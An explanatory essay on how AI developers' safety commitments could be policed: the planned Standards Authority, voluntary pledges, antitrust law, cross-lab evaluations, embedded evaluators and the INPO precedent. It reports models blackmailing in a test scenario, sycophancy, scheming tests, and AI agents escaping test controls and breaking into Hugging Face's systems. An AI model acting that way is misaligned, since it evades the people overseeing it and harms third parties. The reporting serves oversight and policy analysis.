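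The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

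Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal involvement. Stan writes that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's fuller Chinese account of The Information's report, attributes the stall to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

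According to the same account, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. This would help with penalties, because a coalition cannot fairly punish a company for breaking a promise to test "appropriately" until somebody has decided what the word requires.

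The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already does some testing. It had not settled the membership rules either. It did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though it might include them later if their models passed a capability threshold. Stan notes that nobody had set out any enforcement powers.

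One news aggregator has since reported that the authority formally launched, but no better source had confirmed this by early December 2026, and the companies' own target date had not yet passed. The authority is best regarded as a plan, with its power to penalise anyone still undecided.

### Why FINRA can expel a firm

AI companies would need to copy more than FINRA's rulebook, because FINRA's power comes from a statute. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, forbids most firms to trade securities for the public unless they belong to a registered securities association, which for ordinary brokerage means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing this business. It cannot set up a rival association with softer rules, because any association would need to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the markets.

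The SEC also checks how FINRA uses this power. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. A firm that FINRA punishes can ask for a review by the SEC, which can cancel or reduce a penalty it finds excessive. The firm can then go to a federal court of appeals. In November 2024 one such court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC could review the decision. Otherwise, the expulsion could have closed the business before any public body had examined the decision.

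| | FMF | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require membership? | No | No | Yes, for most brokerage firms |
| Can an expelled company carry on its business? | Yes | Yes, under the reported plan | Generally not |
| Who reviews a penalty? | No published procedure | Not settled | The SEC, then the courts |
| Can a company join a laxer body instead? | Yes | Yes | Not in practice |

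FINRA resembles a legume because it controls access to something that every firm needs and cannot get elsewhere. Congress gave it that control. Without a similar law, the Standards Authority, like the FMF, could take away only what its members had chosen to put into it. Accredited auditors could make its approval more valuable if insurers or large customers came to insist on it, but then the insurers or customers would be imposing the penalty.

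FINRA's members also pay for it, so industry funding does not by itself prevent enforcement. A firm cannot avoid FINRA's penalties by withholding its fees, because it needs its membership to stay in business. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, however, could leave the Standards Authority and stop funding it.

### Recent pledges and their penalties

Developers have also joined several looser agreements since September 2026. Their promises differ a good deal, while their penalties hardly differ at all.

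Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Its four points are built around independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

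The implementation plan announced in December gives the companies no such role. CNA reports that each is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and announce by the same date how it will watch for models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance. Each company is therefore checked by its own staff, an auditor it pays and its own directors, and no signatory has to examine another.

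The Paris call, which six governments have backed alongside the companies, goes further in one respect, because its signatories promise to shut down their systems when something goes wrong, to stop the damage spreading. They also promise to allow some independent testing, disclose the risks of their models and follow common technical standards. According to BetaKit, it is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises.

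The Dumfries House Principles are the loosest. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after a meeting at his Scottish property in September. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that, under the principles, developers and companies that deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm in proportion, and that the drafters did not intend the principles to shape regulation. Executives from several leading companies attended the launch, but their attendance committed the companies to very little.

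| Agreement | Companies involved | Dated targets | Penalty announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Paris call | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | None reported | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch | None reported | None |

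The accord's dates still matter. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and failing to do so would embarrass it, as the Seoul deadline embarrassed the companies that published nothing. After that, the accord is harder to police, because the public cannot easily see whether the auditor examined anything important. A company that falsely claimed to have met a target might also face a lawsuit for misleading customers or investors. That would punish only the false claim, so a company could avoid it by admitting it was late.

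### When excluding a rival breaks the law

A coalition that wanted to expel a member would have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a pact among competitors to shut out another company. A business harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses. Three Supreme Court decisions show when exclusion risks breaking the law.

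In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Court ruled on the bylaws of a news agency owned by more than a thousand newspapers. The bylaws forbade members to sell news to outsiders and let a member make it much harder for a local rival to join. The Court held that these rules broke the law, and that joint ownership of something useful did not entitle the members to use it against their competitors.

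*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member of the exchange but relied on private wires to firms that were. The exchange ordered its members to cut the wires and refused to tell him why. Its legal duty to regulate its members could have justified some restraints on competition, but the Court held that it could not justify this one, because the exchange had given Silver no notice of the charges and no chance to answer them.

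The third decision, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), was more favourable to associations. About 100 office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler and shared its profits. They expelled one shop without a hearing or an explanation. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, even without a hearing. A court would have to weigh the expulsion's actual effects on competition unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

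Under these decisions, the more an expulsion hurts an AI developer, the stronger the developer's legal case against it. The FMF could probably expel a member at modest legal risk, because a developer can compete without the FMF's reports, but for the same reason expulsion would not hurt the member much. If developers needed the Standards Authority's approval to sell a model, expulsion would be a serious penalty, and the expelled company would have a much stronger case in court.

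The coalition could state in advance which breaches lead to which penalties, let the accused company respond, leave the decision to people who do not work for that company's rivals, and offer an excluded company a way to rejoin. A court might still disapprove, but each step would make it easier to show that the members acted on a broken safety commitment and were not just removing a competitor. This would be harder for the FMF to show because its board consists of members' representatives.

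### The request for a waiver

Developers have worried more about agreeing to slow down than about expelling one another. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

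Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, argued that companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Other officials, past and present, thought antitrust law already left the companies enough room to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who invited developers to bring him their concerns, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head, who said that competition law does not prohibit genuine work on safety. In 2014 the two agencies jointly stated that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Much of the information shared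 through the FMF, such as jailbreaks and signs of an attack, is close to what that statement covers.

Agreements about when to release a model, how much to spend on training it or how capable to make it raise antitrust questions because they limit what companies offer their customers. A developer is free to slow down on its own, but if several agree to do so, enforcers have to ask whether the agreement is a safety measure or a cartel. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department beforehand and ask whether it would sue, but a favourable reply would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

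On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Their evidence consists largely of public statements. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the heads of the other companies endorsed Amodei's proposal the day he published it. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that a joint slowdown makes paid subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition.

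Public agreement with a rival's essay falls well short of a contract, and no court has decided whether the companies agreed to anything. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case, which was a procedural ruling. Still, a lawsuit like this gives developers a reason to keep their agreements vague, and nobody can enforce a vague agreement.

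The narrow waiver would protect developers' conversations but not the penalties they impose. Developers could agree on tests and thresholds, then face a claim from a company they cut off for ignoring the agreement. An agreement to slow down would need protection for its penalties even more than for its talks, because a developer that secretly kept going while its rivals waited could gain a lead worth far more than its membership. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the choice between ordinary competition law and special protection to a panel of contributors in November, which suggests that American business had not settled it either.

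### Standards that protect incumbents

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has made Ferguson's complaint most sharply. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses the dominant American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. In his view, a small group with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. The Chinese account of the Standards Authority reports a fear that the Authority could shut developers of open models out of standard-setting.

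Many safety requirements take about the same effort for a small company as for a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard requires $20 million of testing and auditing a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. The standard would drive away the small company even if it were more careful than the large one, and so would select for size, much as the lazuli bunting's choice of neighbours selects for dull plumage.

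An expensive test can still be justified. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's if it is equally capable, and people outside the company would bear much of the harm from an accident. The better safeguard is to tie each requirement to what the model can do, so that a company with a less capable model has little to prove. The Standards Authority's reported plan to use a capability threshold would partly do this. But the plan's proponents would still set the threshold, so a rival has good reason to want outsiders involved in that choice.

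The dispute is partly about who helps set the standard. Gomez's company, Cohere, backed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so it does not refuse to make commitments with them. Giving smaller developers, auditors and customers real votes could make a standard harder to dismiss as a cartel, and would make it harder for the three founders to excuse one another's breaches.

### Outside enforcers

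Governments can penalise a developer at no loss to its rivals. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market, which is closer to a legume's sanctions than anything the FMF can threaten.

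A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If skipping a month of testing were worth €100 million to the company, the maximum fine would deter it only if the Commission had more than a one in six chance of catching it and fining it in full. Fines also come slowly, after an investigation and usually an appeal, and a company that expected to win a decisive lead might accept the risk.

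The law applies even to companies that stay out of voluntary schemes. Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but the EU's AI Act still applies to its models in Europe.

Some American states have passed laws that penalise developers for breaking their own safety commitments. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. New York's similar law allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. Unlike the White House accord, these laws make voluntary commitments legally binding. But $1 million is only 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue, so for a company of that size the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine unless violations multiply.

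Penalising a company for breaking its safety framework gives it a reason to write a weaker one that is harder to break. A law that sets a minimum standard limits this, and so does a coalition that compares members' frameworks before they take effect.

Courts could do more than fine companies. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that in November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models, arguing that they endanger the public. The suit is at an early stage. Other plaintiffs accuse Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow down. Each company could answer that accusation by slowing down alone, but the race models explain why it would hesitate.

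## Reciprocal evaluation: finding out whether a member complies

A board of rivals, an insurer or a court can penalise a developer for breaking a safety commitment only if somebody finds out. Legumes can detect a nodule that fixes too little nitrogen, though nobody yet knows how. A developer's competitors and customers get no comparable signal when it skips a safety test, so somebody has to check whether the test was done.

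Someone checking on a developer can look at how its model responds to requests. They can look at the firm's safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and defences against theft. Or they can look at conduct inside the firm before release, such as whether staff ran the promised tests and whether managers acted on the results. Most commitments involve only one of these.

| Commitment | What a checker has to observe | Can a rival check it by using the public model? |
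|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with weapons | Model behaviour | Largely |
| Filters stop harmful requests that the model would answer | Safeguards | Partly, if the filters stay on |
| Thieves cannot copy the model | Safeguards | No |
| The firm tests every model before release | Conduct inside the firm | No |
| The firm delays a model if its safeguards are inadequate | Conduct inside the firm | No |
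| The firm monitors models that its own staff use | Conduct inside the firm | No |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company accessed the other's models through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to build products on a model. Both relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests.

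*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, played the user in long simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored them, nearly always with the models' names hidden.

Overall, the o3 model, which reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users or praising them too readily. In extreme cases, models endorsed what looked like a user's delusions. In a fictional scenario that gave models a reason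 to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a system's built-in instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them, but they were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made up more facts. In tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is meant to serve, Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least often.

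Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its tools to suit Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of conversations. Human testers had developed some of OpenAI's prompts against OpenAI's own models, so the prompts could miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A coalition that relied on tests designed for one member's models could penalise the others by mistake, which would weaken their incentive to comply.

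The exercise revealed little about how either company worked internally. It could not test the filters that both sides had relaxed, and Bowman and colleagues had no access to the models' private reasoning text. The models had been on sale for some time, and OpenAI had released their successor, GPT-5, before the results came out. A developer that had skipped its own tests or ignored bad results would have looked no different from a careful one, as long as its finished model behaved well. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

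Each company still learned something about its own models, and OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. Anthropic was less enthusiastic about repeating them. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of their work because such exercises take a lot of organising. They suggested that publishing the tests for anyone to use would scale better.

### An agreement that stalled

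Access to a rival's model can end for reasons unrelated to safety. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic revoked another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's ban on using the model to improve competing products. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI called the dispute unrelated to the joint tests, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. A contract would be a firmer basis for regular checks than researchers' goodwill.

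OpenAI and Anthropic apparently came close to signing a contract to test each other's AI. The first-hand report is The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). Its summary places the idea in "the recent past", before that year's run of security incidents at OpenAI. Other outlets described the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) says the contract would have been legally binding, given each company API access to the other's commercial models, and barred both from keeping data from the tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an investment commentary, claims instead that the companies dropped the deal at the contract stage. The Information's wording fits better with a deal that had lapsed, but the reason it failed is unconfirmed,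 and neither company has announced a signed agreement.

Even if they had signed it, the contract would have let them test the same thing as the 2025 exercise, the behavior of released models, because it offered API access to commercial models. The ban on keeping data would have protected trade secrets, but depending on how the contract defined data, it could also have left a tester without the evidence to prove a finding that the other company disputed.

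Elon Musk of SpaceXAI has proposed that rivals test models before release, when a warning could still prevent harm. But the rival would see an unreleased product, and if its verdict could delay the launch, it would have power over a competitor's sales.

### Rivals as judges

Competitors have some advantages as judges. They know how these models fail and have the staff and computers to test them. They also gain when a rival's fault comes to light, so they might look harder than an outside inspector with no stake in the result.

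The same motive makes their accusations suspect, and it weakens when the testing is mutual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a serious fault in a rival's model brings a developer 2 units of new business and costs the rival 5. If two developers test each other only once, each does best to publish whatever it finds. If they expect to test each other every year, the first to publish gains 2 units, but the rival then publishes in return, and from then on each gains 2 and loses 5 a year, a net loss of 3. Keeping quiet is then better for both as long as the chance of another round each year is above 40%. The prospect of meeting again, which usually helps partners cooperate, here helps them hide faults from the public.

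A company that stays silent about faults in a rival's models takes a greater risk if other people test the same models, because both companies would be embarrassed if a university found a fault that the company had failed to report. Mutual testing is therefore more trustworthy for public models, which anyone can examine, than for unreleased ones.

The 2025 exercise showed little sign of either malice or leniency. Anthropic reported that o3 did at least as well as its own models, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at following built-in instructions. Each company also published unflattering results about the other. They exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which could also have been an opportunity to soften the reports. The exercise was also only one round, on models already in use, with no penalty at stake, so it is weak evidence of how the companies would behave if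 a member could lose its place in a coalition over a bad result.

Secrecy is harder to get around. Deciding whether a firm acted properly before release may require access to its training methods, internal test results and staff discussions, which are what a competitor would most like to see. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public at about the same time. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that executives at both pressed their financial advisers about the other's plans, and that some banks set up internal barriers to prevent leaks. Neither company is likely to let the other's staff read its internal files.

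### Evaluators inside the firm

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Only the first step can be taken by a developer alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match the commitment and give evaluators access like an employee's.

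Evaluators of this kind can look at conduct inside the firm without working for a competitor. Earlier outside testing mostly concerned the model. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model miss too much. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the firm's monitoring and procedures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion,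 but its point about timing still holds.

Under arrangements Anthropic announced on 15 October, six people from METR received company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared trade secrets would leak.

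OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ. Apollo is looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls. Transluce, a research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of how models behave. METR is examining alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

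| Evaluator | Firm | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | About as much as the firm's own risk teams | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, which studies biological risks | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential material |
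| Transluce | OpenAI | Approved models, documents and researchers, for six weeks | An independent assessment of OpenAI's tests |

The differences between the two firms' terms matter most when an evaluator wants to ask employees what happened. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list can approach Apollo's evaluators, but must involve the company before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test is unlikely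 to tell an evaluator if the company has to be involved first.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Information from conversations is also harder to use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Thezvi concludes that the programme is worth having but falls short of Altman's promise.

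Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It notes that OpenAI described METR's scope as narrower than METR had proposed in October. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

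Anthropic also has too few evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent and hold no equity in the company. The company has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established process, while six people can cover only a small part of a laboratory's work.

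The bank comparison also fails because Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss examiners required by law. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has some reason to be lenient. The right to publish without approval, and to describe what the company withheld, limits this pressure. Working for several developers would limit it further, since an evaluator would depend less on any one of them. METR already has teams or projects at both companies, which makes it the closest thing the industry has to a common inspector.

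### Common measures

Evaluators with deep access to one firm cannot easily tell whether it does better or worse than another. Peas penalise a strain according to how it performs relative to others on the same plant, and a coalition would need a shared measure to compare its members in this way.

The FMF's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out cyberattacks is a step towards a common standard. If members use the same scale, a company that receives a report of a severe jailbreak will understand "severe" as the sender meant it. The members could also agree to fix faults above a given rating within a set time, which would make a vague promise specific enough for others to check.

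But the scale rates weaknesses, and we can learn little about a firm from those ratings. The number of severe jailbreaks known in a company's model depends on how many people have looked for them, so a company that never pays testers could have none on record. If the FMF penalised members for severe ratings, members would have reason to report fewer jailbreaks or argue for lower scores. A fairer test of compliance would be how quickly a member fixed a fault after learning of it.

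The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what a company does. Its winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators under six headings, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Because the index relies mostly on public information and companies' survey answers, a company with sound practices scores badly if it discloses little, and a company can score well by describing good procedures it doesn't follow. The index can therefore embarrass a company that doesn't publish a test, but it probably wouldn't reveal that a published test was careless.

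Embedded evaluators could supply what the index lacks if several of them answered the same few questions about each firm, such as whether it finished its promised tests before release and whether anyone overruled them. They could publish the answers without exposing technical secrets.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The American nuclear industry has done something close to this for more than 45 years. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. Every American operator of commercial reactors belongs to it. The classic account is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

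About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. The team spends about two weeks watching how the plant runs. It looks at equipment and conduct, including how operators handle a shift, whether maintenance crews follow procedures and whether managers correct known faults. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

The public does not see the ratings. Rees described how chief executives learned one another's results at a private annual meeting, where a poor rating embarrassed them in front of the people whose opinion they valued most. Privacy encourages staff to be frank with the inspectors, and INPO has defended it firmly. INPO gave some reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, on condition that the agency keep them confidential. When an advocacy group sued for the reports, a federal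 appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them.

Insurance gives operators another reason, besides embarrassment, to cooperate with INPO. The NRC requires operators to insure their plants against the cost of an accident on site. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore have trouble getting the insurance it is legally required to carry. The insurer also has its own reason to care about a poor rating, since it would pay for much of the damage from an accident.

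Rees, who examined the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC standing behind it. INPO's peer inspections had found the problem at the plant, but its criticism of management had little effect for years. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO sent the company a severe assessment of its senior management, and the chairman and president soon left.

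Safety at American plants improved greatly in INPO's first decade. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Both INPO's visits and the NRC's inspections missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

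INPO avoided the worst problem of having rivals judge one another because its members were hardly rivals. In the 1980s most were utilities with a monopoly in their own region, so a company could not use its maintenance methods to win another's customers. An AI developer's methods, by contrast, are a large part of what it sells. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute along INPO's lines, but warned that competition and worries about proprietary technology would make this harder for them.

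From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman found in a 2014 study that safety did not deteriorate afterward, and that some measures improved. INPO and the NRC continued their inspections throughout, so this is evidence that peer review can survive price competition when a regulator remains in place, but not that it can survive competition over technology.

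An AI version of INPO could copy its staffing model. Permanent staff would lead each visit, and people on loan from developers would either join only the parts that exposed no trade secrets or come from companies that do not compete directly with the one under review. The planned Standards Authority could take on this role if its founders allowed it. It would still lack the backing of an insurer that developers need and a regulator with power comparable to closing a nuclear plant. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly supporting two proposals in Congress in September 2026 that would provide part of that backing. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. The other proposal, which senators from both parties were still drafting, would let the Secretary of Commerce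 require safety tests before release.

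## Shared consequences: when one developer's lapse harms the others

An accident can expose a broken safety commitment that no evaluator has noticed. The accident may also hurt the company responsible without anyone deciding to impose a penalty, for example if customers leave or fixing the problem delays its next model. This is partner fidelity feedback, which is weak in legumes when many strains of rhizobia share a plant, because they also share the loss.

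The same problem arises among companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safety check saves a developer $10 million and adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm. The check is worth doing, because skipping it causes $50 million of harm on average. But the developer loses by skipping it only if it bears more than a fifth of that harm. If it bears a tenth, it saves $10 million and loses $5 million on average, which leaves it $5 million ahead.

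### Shared reputation in the chemical industry

Share prices give a rough idea of how this harm spreads. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) studied 735 companies with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. It compared each company's share price over the five days after an accident with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. The study left out the Bhopal disaster because it was so extreme.

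An average accident, which injured three or four employees, reduced the value of the company at fault by about 1.4%. A death reduced it by another 2.6%. Other companies in the same line of business also lost value, by an amount that changed over time.

| Period | Other companies' loss after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
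| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

In an industry of ten equally valuable companies, these figures imply that before Bhopal the nine bystanders together lost about twice as much as the company at fault, and just after it about seven times as much. The comparison is approximate because the 1.4% is an average over all three periods. Larger losses give bystanders more reason to police one another, but don't make the company at fault more careful, because it doesn't bear its rivals' losses.

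Large companies lost a much smaller share of their value after their own accidents. Barnett and King suggest this is because large companies have better public relations and more varied businesses. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also sell many things besides AI, so a lapse might hurt their share prices less than it would hurt a company that depends on its models.

After Responsible Care began, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected than non-members from accidents elsewhere. Barnett and King found no sign that the effect of Bhopal had worn off with time. They think the programme worked by improving communication, since it encouraged companies to open their plants to visitors and explain the risks to local people. That would explain how it could calm investors without reducing members' pollution. An AI coalition that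 reassured the public equally well could protect every developer's reputation without making any of them safer, and would leave them with less reason to police one another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with some of their safeguards reduced, the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

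The agents were trying to complete a hacking test called ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But OpenAI had already missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

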